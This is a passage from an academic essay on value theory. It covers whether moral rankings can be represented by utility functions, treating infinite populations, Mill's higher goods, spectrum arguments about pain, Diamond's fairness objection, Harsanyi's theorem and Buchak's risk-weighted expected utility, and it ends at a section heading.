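Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 0 gives 0.02 in every row. Average utilitarianism matches it only when the background population is much larger than the possible future population, which requires something like including all past vertebrates in the background.

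An average utilitarian could avoid these results by counting only individuals whom her choices could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that people who share this view could then work against each other. Suppose A can create someone with a welfare of 0 who lives now, or someone with −1 who lives later. B will then create either three people with 5 each or one person with 6. If A creates the person with 0, that person will be in B's past and won't count for her, so B will choose the one person with 6, and A's average will be 3. If A creates the person with −1, that person will still count for B, who will choose the three people because the average will then be 3.5 rather than 2.5. A's average will also be 3.5, so A will create the person with −1, although both would have preferred the person with 0 followed by the three with 5.

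The Egyptology objection also remains despite the convergence results. In a large world, average utilitarianism behaves like a sum whose critical level is the average welfare of the background population, including the ancient Egyptians.

### Infinite populations

With infinitely many people, two modest requirements can together rule out a utility function. Basu and Mitra proved that, for an endless sequence of generations, no real-valued function satisfies both equal treatment and sensitivity to every gain.

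A utility function can easily meet either condition without the other. Suppose every generation's welfare is between 0 and 1. If we give the generations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the weighted sum is finite and rises whenever any generation gains. But it doesn't treat generations equally, because it assigns 1/2 to a history in which only the first generation has 1 and the rest have 0, and 1/4 to one in which only the second generation has 1. Maximin treats generations equally, but it doesn't always rise when a generation gains, because it assigns 0 to both of these histories and also to one in which every generation has 0.

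Some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both requirements, as Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980, but no real-valued function can represent such a ranking. Relaxing sensitivity doesn't help much, since Crespo and colleagues show that the impossibility remains even if gains to finitely many people need not count as improvements.

A preference for equality makes a utility function even harder to find. Alcantud's *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* finds that for infinite populations, real-valued functions conflict almost universally with principles that strictly favour reducing inequality, including the Pigou-Dalton condition. But in a finite population, the sum of the square roots of people's welfare levels treats everyone equally and increases with every gain and every Pigou-Dalton transfer.

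## What if no amount of a lesser good can match a higher one?

The sum of square roots favours people who are badly off, but enough small gains to happy people can still outweigh rescuing someone from misery. John Stuart Mill thought some goods don't trade off in this way. He held that one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both well would not give it up for any quantity of the other. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) traces such views from Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century to Derek Parfit. Parfit compares a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity, an endless life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Each drab day would have some value for him, but he claims that no number of them could be as good as the century.

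Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish strong from weak superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if a single item of the first is better than any number of items of the second. It is weakly superior if some number of items of the first is better than any number of the second. Parfit's claim requires only weak superiority, because he can think that a century of ecstasy is better than the Drab Eternity without thinking that one second of ecstasy is.

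### Two models of one judgement

Suppose a life contains h higher goods and n lesser goods, where h and n are whole numbers, and one higher good outranks any number of lesser ones. We can represent the life by the pair (h, n) and rank the pairs lexically, comparing higher goods first. Value is then additive, because the pair for a whole is the sum of the pairs for its parts. For example, (1, 3) and (0, 5) add up to (1, 8).

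No additive function with real values can represent this ranking. If each higher good adds a million and each lesser good adds a thousandth, then a billion lesser goods match one higher good, and a billion and one outweigh it. Making the lesser goods worth less only raises the number needed, since enough copies of any positive real number exceed any other real number. The infinitesimals that Rizza uses for lexical rankings avoid the problem. If h higher goods and n lesser goods have the value h + εn, where ε is infinitesimal, the function is additive, but no finite number of lesser goods adds up to 1, the value of one higher good.

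We can also keep the real numbers and give up additivity:

v = h + (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

The first lesser good adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4, the third adds 1/8, and together they never reach 1.

| Higher goods h | Lesser goods n | Pair | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | (0, 2) | 0.75 |
| 0 | 10 | (0, 10) | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

Both models give the same ranking. An extra higher good adds 1 to v, which is more than any difference in lesser goods, and if h is the same, more lesser goods give a higher v. We can therefore describe Mill's judgement as additive without real numbers or as non-additive with them. (The function v is still a sum of one term for each *kind* of good, like the earlier function for lies and welfare. It isn't a sum over the individual goods.)

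Every real-valued utility function for this ranking has a ceiling like the one in the second model, since it must assign any number of lesser goods less than it assigns one higher good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz credit a general version of this result to Karsten Klint Jensen. The ceiling therefore doesn't require the belief that lesser goods really lose value as they accumulate. James Griffin, who defended a similar priority, explicitly denied that it came from diminishing value. He could accept the numbers in the table as only a record of the order.

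According to Jonathan Riley, a hedonist like Mill must hold either that a higher pleasure is worth some finite number of lower ones or that it is infinitely more valuable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this assumes additivity, since a higher pleasure of finite value can outrank any number of lower ones if the lower ones' total value has a ceiling. They add that if higher pleasures are infinitely valuable, it is hard to count two as better than one. Pairs that list higher pleasures first and lower ones second avoid this problem because (2, 0) ranks above (1, 0).

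The two models rank outcomes differently if the higher good can vary continuously. The lexical ranking of pairs then has no utility function, for the same reason that the ranking of suffering and pleasure has none. The formula with a ceiling is still a utility function, but for a different ranking. It gives 1 to one full unit of the higher good and 1.4 to nine tenths of a unit with one lesser good, so a single lesser good can make up for losing a tenth of a unit, even though no number of them can match a full unit. Even when both goods come in whole numbers, the models can rank risky options differently.

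### Are these organic unities?

On the second model, each of the first two lesser goods is worth 1/2 by itself, but together they are worth 3/4. The interaction term is −1/4, so the pair looks like one of Moore's organic unities. Erik Carlson argues that organic unities can't reasonably explain why we refuse such trade-offs. He adds that we can reconcile the refusals with additive value only by giving up some traditional claims about intrinsic value. One claim we could give up is that a single real number can measure how good something is.

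In *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*, Carlson (2016) suggests that an organic unity is a whole that involves a violation of monotonicity, the condition that adding the same thing to two items never changes which is better. This definition helps to show why the explanation fails. Chisholm's example of the paintings and the music violates monotonicity, but the ranking of higher and lesser goods doesn't. If one life ranks above another, adding the same goods to both leaves the first ahead. The −1/4 comes from the choice of scale, and no such term appears when we use pairs.

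This supports Carlson's claim about strong superiority, but weak superiority without strong superiority conflicts with monotonicity. Suppose a thousand drab years are at least as good as one second of ecstasy. If monotonicity holds, we can replace the roughly three billion seconds in the Century of Ecstasy one at a time, each with a thousand drab years, and the life never gets worse. About three trillion drab years are then at least as good as the Century of Ecstasy, which Parfit denies. He must either say that one second of ecstasy is better than any number of drab years, or give up monotonicity and so accept organic unities in Carlson's sense.

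Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves the general result that any weakly superior good is also strongly superior. Cato assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive and that replacing a part with one at least as good never makes the whole worse. As Cato explains, this result defeats Griffin's version of the view, on which enough of a higher good outranks any amount of a lesser one, but small amounts of the higher good do not. Griffin assumed that he could combine this view with additive value.

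### Breaks along a series of goods

Jesper Ryberg tried to show that there are no higher pleasures. He considered a series of pleasures that starts with a supposedly higher one and ends with a lower one, each only slightly less valuable than the one before. If the first pleasure outranks any amount of the final one, he argued, then some pleasure in the series must outrank any amount of the next, which is not credible when the two are so similar.

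Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply with a counterexample in *Millian Superiorities*. Three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further item of the same good adds half as much as the one before.

| | One item | Two items | Three items | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Second good | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third good | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One item of the first good is better than any number of the third, because its value of 5 exceeds the third good's ceiling of 4. But three items of the second good are better than one of the first, and three of the third are better than one of the second. So the first good is strongly superior to the third, although no good is strongly superior to the next.

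The example relies on violating monotonicity, the principle that replacing a part of a whole with one at least as good never makes the whole worse. If monotonicity held, we could replace two items of the first good with six of the second without making anything worse, but the two are worth 7.5 and the six are worth less than 6. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, given monotonicity, if the first good in a series is strongly superior to the last, then some good in the series is strongly superior to the next. Cato extends this to series whose first good is only weakly superior to the last.

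Ryberg is right, however, about weak superiority. If a ranking is complete and transitive and the first good in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, then some good is weakly superior to the next, even without monotonicity. To see why, take three goods, a, b and c, and suppose that m items of a are better than any number of c. There are two possibilities:

- The m items of a are also better than any number of b. Then a is weakly superior to b.
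- Some number of b is at least as good as the m items of a. By transitivity, that number of b is better than any number of c, so b is weakly superior to c.

For a longer series, we can repeat the argument with b in place of a until we find the break. The table has two breaks. Two items of the first good are worth 7.5, which is above the second good's ceiling, and two items of the second are worth 4.5, which is above the third's.

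When they published this result in 2005, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could not agree on what to conclude from it. One option is to deny that small steps can ever lead from a superior good to an inferior one. The other is to accept that a good can be weakly superior to something only slightly worse. Ten years later they suggested that the answer may depend on the goods. It is hard to believe that enough of one pleasure is better than any amount of a slightly less intense one. Such superiority is less surprising if well-being depends on a list of different goods that includes achievement or other forms of excellence.

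### From torture to mild pain

The best-known series of this kind involves pain. Stuart Rachels (1998) used such examples to argue that "better than" isn't transitive, and Larry Temkin developed the argument. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) presents Rachels's series as 26 outcomes labelled A to Z. A is a year of excruciating agony. Each later outcome lasts twice as long as the one before, with slightly less intense pain, until Z, which is 2²⁵ years (more than 33 million) of mild pain.

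Each outcome seems worse than the one before, because the pain is nearly as intense and lasts twice as long. But Z seems better than A to many people. In Temkin's version, quoted in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, the series starts with two years of torture and ends with a hangnail that lasts throughout an extremely long life. The same reasoning works if the number of people increases instead of the duration, so that the series starts with one person's torture and ends with mild headaches for an enormous number of people.

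These spectrum arguments show that four claims conflict:

1. **Small steps.** A finite series of intensities leads from agony to mild pain, with only a slight difference between neighbours.
2. **Trade-offs.** For any duration of pain at one intensity, some longer duration at the next intensity down is worse.
3. **No match.** A year of agony is worse than any duration of mild pain.
4. **Transitivity.** "Worse than" is transitive.

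The first claim has to specify a finite series. If we started at an intensity of 27 and lowered it by 1, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, it would never fall below 25, and we would never reach mild pain.

The first two claims let us move from a year of agony to mild pain in steps, where each step is a slightly milder pain that lasts long enough to be worse than the one before. By transitivity, the mild pain at the end is worse than the agony, which contradicts the third claim. If we keep the first three claims and give up transitivity, each outcome is worse than the one before, but the first is worse than the last. No utility function, ordered list or set of functions can represent this cycle.

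Rejecting additive aggregation doesn't produce a cycle by itself. It supports only the third claim, which is compatible with a complete and transitive ranking, as both models of Mill's judgement show. The cycle also requires the second claim, which fits best with an additive theory, because if we multiply intensity by duration, a large enough difference in duration always makes up for a slight difference in intensity.

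| Reply | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Badness is intensity times duration | No match |
| The badness of a longer pain has a ceiling | Trade-offs, once the pain has lasted long enough |
| Some intensity outranks everything below it | Trade-offs, at one step |
| Some neighbours are not comparable | Trade-offs, without saying that the milder pain is better |
| "Worse than" has cycles | Transitivity |

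### A ceiling or a sharp break

To compare the additive reply with the ceiling, suppose the intensity falls from 27 in A to 2 in Z. The additive measure multiplies intensity by the number of years, t, while the measure with a ceiling multiplies intensity by 1 − 2⁻ᵗ.

| Outcome | Intensity | Years | Additive badness | Badness with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 1 | 27 | 13.5 |
| B | 26 | 2 | 52 | 19.5 |
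| C | 25 | 4 | 100 | 23.4 |
| D | 24 | 8 | 192 | 23.9 |
| E | 23 | 16 | 368 | just under 23 |
| Z | 2 | 33,554,432 | 67,108,864 | just under 2 |

On the additive measure, every step makes things worse and Z is by far the worst outcome. With a ceiling, the steps from A to D make things worse, but the step from D to E makes them better, because no duration of pain at intensity 23 can be as bad as eight years at 24. A year of agony is then worse than any duration of mild pain.

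This ceiling has the unattractive consequence that further centuries of torture eventually hardly matter. After 20 years of the worst agony in the table, another 980 years add less than 0.00003 to its badness, while a single year of the mildest pain has a badness of 1. A function that approached its ceiling more slowly would only delay the problem.

Someone who thinks that further torture always matters just as much can instead use a lexical ranking, on which any duration of pain above a certain intensity is worse than any duration of pain below it. A day of pain just above that intensity would then be worse than a million years of pain just below it. This is also hard to accept, but the result about weak superiority applies to pains as well as goods, so anyone who accepts the third claim and has a complete and transitive ranking must accept, at some step, that a long enough pain is worse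 than any duration of a slightly milder one.

Vagueness may explain why no particular step looks like the right place for the break. Nebel tentatively suggests that the spectrum arguments are instances of the paradox of the heap. We can reject the claim that every step makes things worse without being able to identify a step that doesn't. In *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, Thomas (2021) grants that spectrum arguments and heap arguments differ in form, but argues that vagueness gives rise to at least some spectrum arguments and may often be their most natural explanation.

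### Giving up completeness

A ranking with gaps doesn't have to rank any pain below a slightly milder one, because it can leave the two unranked. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a version of their result for incomplete rankings, which implies that at some step no duration of the milder pain is worse than a certain duration of the more intense one. Ordinary gaps close if we improve one option enough. A safe enough journey to Britain, for instance, would make leaving better for Sartre's student. With the pains, even millions of extra years of the milder one wouldn't settle the comparison. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) call this radical incommensurability and consider it a significant drawback.

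Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) explain why each step might still look like a change for the worse. They discuss a series of populations that leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of excellent lives there is a better, much larger one whose lives are barely worth living. They argue that some populations in the series are only *almost* better than the ones before, and "almost better" isn't transitive.

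For example, take 25 rankings of the pains from A to Z, each with a sharp break at a different one of the 25 steps. On each ranking, every step except the break makes things worse, and everything after the break is better than everything before it. Each step therefore makes things worse on 24 of the 25 rankings, but Z is better than A on all of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare cases like this to Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, although no individual voter has cyclic preferences.

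Nebel objects to replies that treat some neighbouring outcomes in a series as on a par. He uses a series in which each outcome mixes pleasure and pain. It starts with a year of agony and about 100 million years of mild pleasure, and ends with three years of ecstasy and 33 million years of mild pain. At each step the pain becomes milder and lasts twice as long, while the pleasure becomes more intense and lasts half as long. Each outcome seems worse than the one before, but the first seems bad and the last seems good.

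Nebel then assumes that anything bad is worse than anything comparable that isn't bad. If the second outcome were not bad, it would be better than the first, so it couldn't be worse than the first or on a par with it. The second outcome must therefore be bad, and the same reasoning applies at every step, so the last outcome, which seemed good, must be bad too.

A defender of parity has a good reason to reject the assumption. Suppose two functions represent the ranking, zero is neutral on both, and an outcome is bad only if it scores below zero on both. One outcome scores −1 on each function and is bad. Another scores 1 on the first function and −2 on the second, so it isn't bad. But the two functions rank these outcomes in opposite orders, so the bad outcome isn't worse than the other.

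### Accepting the cycle

Temkin explains that transitivity could fail if different factors matter in different comparisons. Duration may decide which of two pains of similar intensity is worse, while intensity may decide between agony and a hangnail. He later concluded only that claims we find compelling cannot all be true, and did not go as far as rejecting transitivity.

Nebel mainly argues that accepting a cycle has consequences worse than losing transitivity. He adds three years of ecstasy to every outcome in Rachels's series and supposes that this exactly balances the year of agony, so A is neutral. Some later outcome, such as D, is surely bad. He also assumes that anything worse than something bad is bad. Since each outcome is worse than the one before, everything after D is bad, including Z. But if A is worse than Z, then A must be bad too, although he chose the amount of ecstasy to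 make it neutral.

People who accept the cycle must therefore say that something can be worse than a bad outcome without being bad, or that none of these outcomes is bad. Both options are much harder to believe than a ceiling or a vague break. The argument doesn't assume transitivity, so they can't dismiss it as begging the question.

The apparent cycle may also have a psychological explanation. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity* (2008) attributes it partly to similarity-based decision-making, in which people ignore a feature on which two options are nearly alike and decide by one on which they clearly differ. Neighbouring pains have nearly the same intensity, so duration decides every step. But the 25 slight drops in intensity that people ignore add up to the difference between agony and a hangnail. If this explanation is correct, it gives us most reason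 to distrust the judgement that every step makes things worse.

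## Does non-additive value conflict with expected utility?

Moral choices usually involve risk, so a moral view has to rank acts whose outcomes are uncertain. The standard method ranks them by expected utility, a probability-weighted sum of the utilities of their possible outcomes. Someone who denies that value is additive can still accept this method, because it sums over alternative outcomes, only one of which will happen, and not over the parts of a single outcome, which all happen together.

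### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which rankings of lotteries follow expected utility, and Demski lists the four axioms they used. Two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The others are:

- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
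- **Independence:** if one lottery is better than another, it is still better after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

To see the appeal of independence, suppose you choose between lotteries p and q, and then someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, you get the lottery you chose, and if it lands tails, you get a third lottery, r. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, so you should choose p if it is better than q.

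According to the theorem, a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function on outcomes. Any two such functions differ only in their zero and their unit, so the utilities form an interval scale.

We can find utilities by comparing outcomes with lotteries. For the moralist who ranks forgiveness after an apology best and forgiveness without one worst, we set the utilities of these outcomes to 1 and 0. By continuity, some lottery between them is exactly as good as a rejected apology. If that lottery gives a 90% chance of the best outcome, the rejected apology has a utility of 0.9. By independence, we can replace each outcome in a lottery with the equivalent chance of the best outcome. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the lottery's expected utility.

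### Organic unities in a lottery

Moore's view of cruelty fits this theory without adjustment. Suppose the invented values from before are utilities of this kind, with 0 for nothing and −20 for pleasure taken in someone's pain. An act that is equally likely to lead to the cruel outcome or to nothing has an expected utility of −10. The calculation uses −20 for the cruel outcome as a whole, so it doesn't matter that the pleasure and the pain would add up to −5 if their separate values were summed.

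Lotteries even provide a test for interaction between parts. Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toss | Pleasure alone (5) | Pain alone (−10) | −2.5 |
| Second toss | Pleasure taken in pain (−20) | Nothing (0) | −10 |

Each toss gives an even chance of the pleasure and an even chance of the pain, so the tosses would be equally good if utility were additive across these parts. The second is worse by 7.5, half the size of the interaction term, −15. Someone who prefers the first toss because the pleasure and the pain can't occur together violates none of the axioms.

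### A fair chance

Expected utility has more trouble with values that depend on what might have happened. Peter Diamond raised the best-known case in 1967, when he objected to John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2023) illustrates it with one kidney and two patients, here called Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have waited equally long.

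| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

It is equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney, but many people think it is better to toss a coin than to give it to either of them outright. Expected utility can't represent this view. Equally good outcomes must have the same utility, u, so the toss has an expected utility of 0.5u + 0.5u = u, the same as giving Ann the kidney, whatever number u is.

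Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* defends a related judgement, that it is better, other things being equal, to raise the survival chance of someone more likely to die than of someone less likely to. If Ann has a 10% chance of surviving and Bob has 80%, an extra five percentage points should go to Ann, even though giving them to Bob would save the same expected number of lives. Stefánsson argues that standard prioritarian and rank-weighted views can't accommodate such judgements, because those views are based on how people end up.

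John Broome replies to Diamond by including the unfairness in the outcome. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney through favouritism" are different outcomes, and the second is worse. If their utilities are 10 and 9, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 10, and giving Ann the kidney without a toss has an expected utility of 9. Describing outcomes this way seems natural, since we already distinguish between getting something honestly and dishonestly.

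The worry is that the same method can make any preference fit expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we count "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" as different outcomes, her preferences no longer form a cycle. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote Amos Tversky's warning that without constraints on how outcomes are described, the theory becomes empty.

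Broome's constraint distinguishes outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. James Dreier objects that a preference someone *could* rationally have may not be the one that actually explains her choices. Schwarz objects to such constraints because people can also have irrational preferences between outcomes that the constraints would treat as the same.

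Both objections are about describing a person's preferences, and they matter less for a moral ranking, where we can ask directly whether a difference between outcomes is morally important. Favouritism is plausibly important, because people object to it even when they know exactly who got the kidney. The mere fact that C was the alternative to A is not important unless somebody can explain why it matters. Broome's reply to Diamond therefore has content, but it depends on a moral judgement that the axioms don't supply.

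It also creates a technical problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that we can rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that is certain to result in "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss". That lottery is impossible, because a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair.

One solution is to use a theory that doesn't require such lotteries. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome 1990) explains one that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed. It ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their actual probabilities. The theory doesn't require anyone to imagine outcomes with arbitrary probabilities, and it doesn't need the independence axiom.

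Bradley and Stefánsson build on Jeffrey's theory by letting the utility of an outcome depend on the chances that led to it. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, similarly extends Jeffrey's theory to what could have happened but didn't. On both approaches, a fair toss can be better than giving Ann the kidney. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that theirs may be too permissive without further constraints, which is another form of the worry about emptiness.

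### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism relies on a theorem he proved in 1955. As Broome states it, the theorem has three assumptions: each person's preferences follow expected utility, so do the social preferences, and the social preferences are Paretian. The last condition requires society to be indifferent between two prospects if everyone is, and to prefer one if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. (With a suitable choice of units for each person, it is a plain sum.)

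The test for interaction in the cruelty example shows why. Suppose Ann and Bob can each end up with a utility of 1 or 0:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Opposite fates | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

1. Both tosses give Ann an expected utility of 1/2, so she is indifferent between them, and so is Bob.
2. By the Paretian condition, the tosses are equally good for society.
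3. If v is social utility, then v(1, 1) + v(0, 0) = v(1, 0) + v(0, 1), because the two sides are twice the expected utilities of the two tosses.
4. The interaction term for Ann's and Bob's utilities, v(1, 1) − v(1, 0) − v(0, 1) + v(0, 0), is therefore 0.

The same reasoning applies at every level of utility, so only a weighted sum of people's utilities is possible. The parts of a cruel act can interact under expected utility, but here the Paretian condition rules out interaction between people's utilities.

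An egalitarian may well prefer the shared fate, which is certain to produce equality. She then has to reject one of the assumptions or argue that Ann and Bob aren't indifferent. For example, she could say that inequality harms the person who has less. If being worse off than the other person lowers someone's utility from 0 to −0.2, opposite fates give each of them an expected utility of 0.4, and both prefer the shared fate. This satisfies the theorem, but it requires inequality to be bad *for* somebody, which Larry Temkin denies in his reply to the levelling-down objection.

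If she doesn't want to say this, she can reject the Paretian condition for prospects and keep it for outcomes, which economists call the ex post approach. Prioritarians may have to take this approach too. Suppose a coin toss would give one person a welfare of 10 and the other 0, while a safe policy would give them 4 each. The toss gives each person an expected welfare of 5. But the sum of the square roots of their welfare is 3.16 however the coin lands, compared with 4 for the safe policy. A prioritarian who maximises the expected value of this sum will choose the safe policy, even if both people would rather have the toss.

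Broome reports the argument for the ex post approach that people's preferences about prospects depend on their beliefs about probabilities as well as on what they want. Democracy may require society to respect people's wants, but it less clearly requires society to defer to their beliefs. He then gives a powerful objection, that preferences about outcomes depend on such beliefs too. Whether I want a swim with friends depends on how likely I think I am to get cramp, and whether I would mind getting cramp depends on how likely I think I am to drown. Broome doesn't consider this objection conclusive, because outcomes might be complete possible worlds, which leave nothing uncertain.

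The argument from beliefs doesn't help the egalitarian much, because everyone agrees about the probabilities of a coin toss. To override Ann's and Bob's indifference, she has to say that the pattern of welfare matters in itself. Still, the Paretian condition is demanding even for people who don't care about equality. Broome explains that if individuals disagree about probabilities, no social preferences can satisfy both expected utility and the Paretian condition.

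The remaining possibility is to keep the Paretian condition and give up expected utility for society. Bradley and Stefánsson consider a choice between giving $100 to Ann and tossing a coin to decide whether she or another person gets it. Suppose that an even chance of $100 is as good for each person as $50, and that a planner who dislikes inequality thinks $100 for one person is only as good as $40 for each. By the Paretian condition, the toss is as good as $50 for each, so she must rank it above giving the money to Ann. She therefore agrees with Diamond's judgement while still respecting everyone's prospects. But she also treats the shared fate and the opposite fates as equally good, so this approach suits people who care about equal chances better than those who care about equal outcomes.

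One objection to Harsanyi's theorem is that it may not support utilitarianism at all, because utilities that represent preferences need not measure well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* follows Broome in calling this the standard objection. If everyone is cautious enough that their utility is the square root of their well-being, the sum of utilities gives extra weight to the worse off, as prioritarianism does. The theorem therefore allows this extra weight, as long as people apply the same weighting to their own gambles.

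Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) reply by starting from a utilitarian who adds up people's utilities and whose ranking, when extended to lotteries, also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the utilities in her sum must be the kind that represent people's preferences about risk. From this they derive that any observer who satisfies the conditions, utilitarian or not, must use a weighted sum. The reply requires the utilitarian to accept the Paretian condition for prospects, and they think it would be strange for Harsanyi to refuse it. A critic who doubts that people's attitudes to risk reveal how much well-being they have can reject this combination of utilitarianism and Harsanyi's conditions.

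### Buchak's alternative

Lara Buchak gives up the independence axiom but still assigns a number to every gamble. On her theory, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the utility of the worse one plus r(p) times the improvement in utility, where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of utility 10 or 0 is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5. With more outcomes, we multiply each further improvement by r of the probability of getting at least that much. Rank-weighted views of equality use a similar rule, with people in place of possible outcomes.

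The theory can allow choices that Maurice Allais defended in 1953 and that expected utility rules out. Baccelli and Mongin describe these choices with prizes in millions of francs. The last column gives values assuming that r(p) = p² and that prizes of 0, 100 and 500 have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Choice | Lottery | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 for certain | 1 |
| First | 10% chance of 500, 89% chance of 100 | 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 |
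| Second | 11% chance of 100 | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| Second | 10% chance of 500 | 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 |

Buchak's rule therefore recommends the certain 100 in the first choice and the chance of 500 in the second. No utility function gives both of these options the higher expected utility. If 0 has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u(100) to be greater than 0.1 × u(500), and the second requires it to be smaller. So a real-valued function represents this ranking of gambles, but it is not an expectation of the prizes' utilities.

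Someone who wants to save expected utility can redescribe the outcomes again. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 may involve regret, which makes it worse than winning nothing in the second choice. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this is incomplete, because a person who takes the certain 100 may also regret missing 500. The recommendation of expected utility then depends on how the two regrets balance.

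*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) describes a more general method of redescribing outcomes so that anyone who follows Buchak's theory maximises an expectation. Whether her theory conflicts with expected utility therefore depends on what an outcome may include. If an outcome may include only the prize, the two conflict.

Buchak's rule doesn't solve Diamond's problem. If we apply it to society's gambles, tossing a coin for the kidney is exactly as good as giving it to Ann, because the outcome is equally good however the coin lands. If we apply it to each patient with r(p) = p² and add the results, the toss is worth a quarter of the kidney's value to each of Ann and Bob. That makes it only half as good as giving the kidney to one of them, because the risk itself is bad for both.

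### Absolute priorities under risk

The function for lies and welfare, −L + arctan(W)/π, ranks every honest outcome above every outcome with a lie. But if the moralist uses it to calculate expected utility, she should sometimes risk a lie. Suppose she can hire a spokesman who would raise welfare from 0 to 10 but has a 10% chance of telling one lie. Hiring him has an expected utility of 0.468 − 0.1 = 0.368, while not hiring him has 0, so she should hire him, and she should do so even if the chance of a lie is 46%.

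Making each lie count for a million instead of 1 preserves the order of the outcomes and rules out the 10% chance of a lie. But she would still accept a one-in-ten-million chance, because this lowers the expected utility by only 0.1. Whatever real numbers we choose, the loss from a lie is finite and the gain from the extra welfare is positive, so the gain exceeds the expected loss if the probability of a lie is small enough.

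A ceiling on the value of lesser goods has the same weakness. In the earlier model of Mill's judgement, one higher good is worth 1 and ten lesser goods are worth 0.999. Expected utility therefore ranks ten lesser goods above a 99% chance of the higher good, even though no number of lesser goods is better than the higher good itself.

A stricter moralist will not accept any chance of a lie in exchange for welfare. She violates continuity, which requires that at some chance of a lie, hiring the spokesman is exactly as good as not hiring him. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, gives the similar example of a theory that forbids any risk of murder, even for a chance of rescuing someone, and concludes that no value function can represent its verdicts by expected value.

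The problem is worse if the stricter moralist ranks acts first by their probability of a lie and then by welfare. Her ranking of outcomes has a utility function because the number of lies is always a whole number. But the probability of a lie can be any real number from 0 to 1, so when she ranks acts, she gives lexical priority to a continuous quantity. By Debreu's proof, her ranking of acts has no utility function, whether or not we require it to be an expectation.

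She could still rank acts by an ordered pair, with the expected number of lies first and expected welfare second. This ranking satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence and violates only continuity. She could also represent it by giving welfare infinitesimal utilities.

The practical consequences are serious, because almost every act carries some risk of almost every wrong. Wedgwood's *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* discusses Seth Lazar's example of Alice, who can survive a lethal attack only by killing Bill. She is nearly certain that Bill ordered the attack, which would make killing him permissible. If she should minimise the expected wrongness of her act, she must let herself die, because that is certain not to be wrong and killing Bill might be. Wedgwood notes that such a rule would forbid all self-defence in the real world. Similarly, welfare would almost never affect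 the decisions of a moralist who gave absolute priority to avoiding any chance of a lie.

She might instead refuse only chances above some threshold, such as 5%, and otherwise choose the act with the most welfare. The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule for acts | Hires the spokesman with a 10% chance of a lie? | Some utility function for acts? | Expected utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of −L + arctan(W)/π | Yes | Yes | Yes |
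| Lowest chance of a lie, then most welfare | No | No | No |
| Chance of a lie at most 5%, then most welfare | No | Yes | No |

A utility function can represent the threshold rule because the rule sorts acts into only two classes before comparing welfare. But if the moralist hires ten spokesmen, each with an independent 4% chance of lying once, each hire passes the test even though the chance of at least one lie is about 34%. Awkwardly, she would have to reject the ten hires as a single plan while permitting each one separately.

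### Can expected value represent every moral theory?

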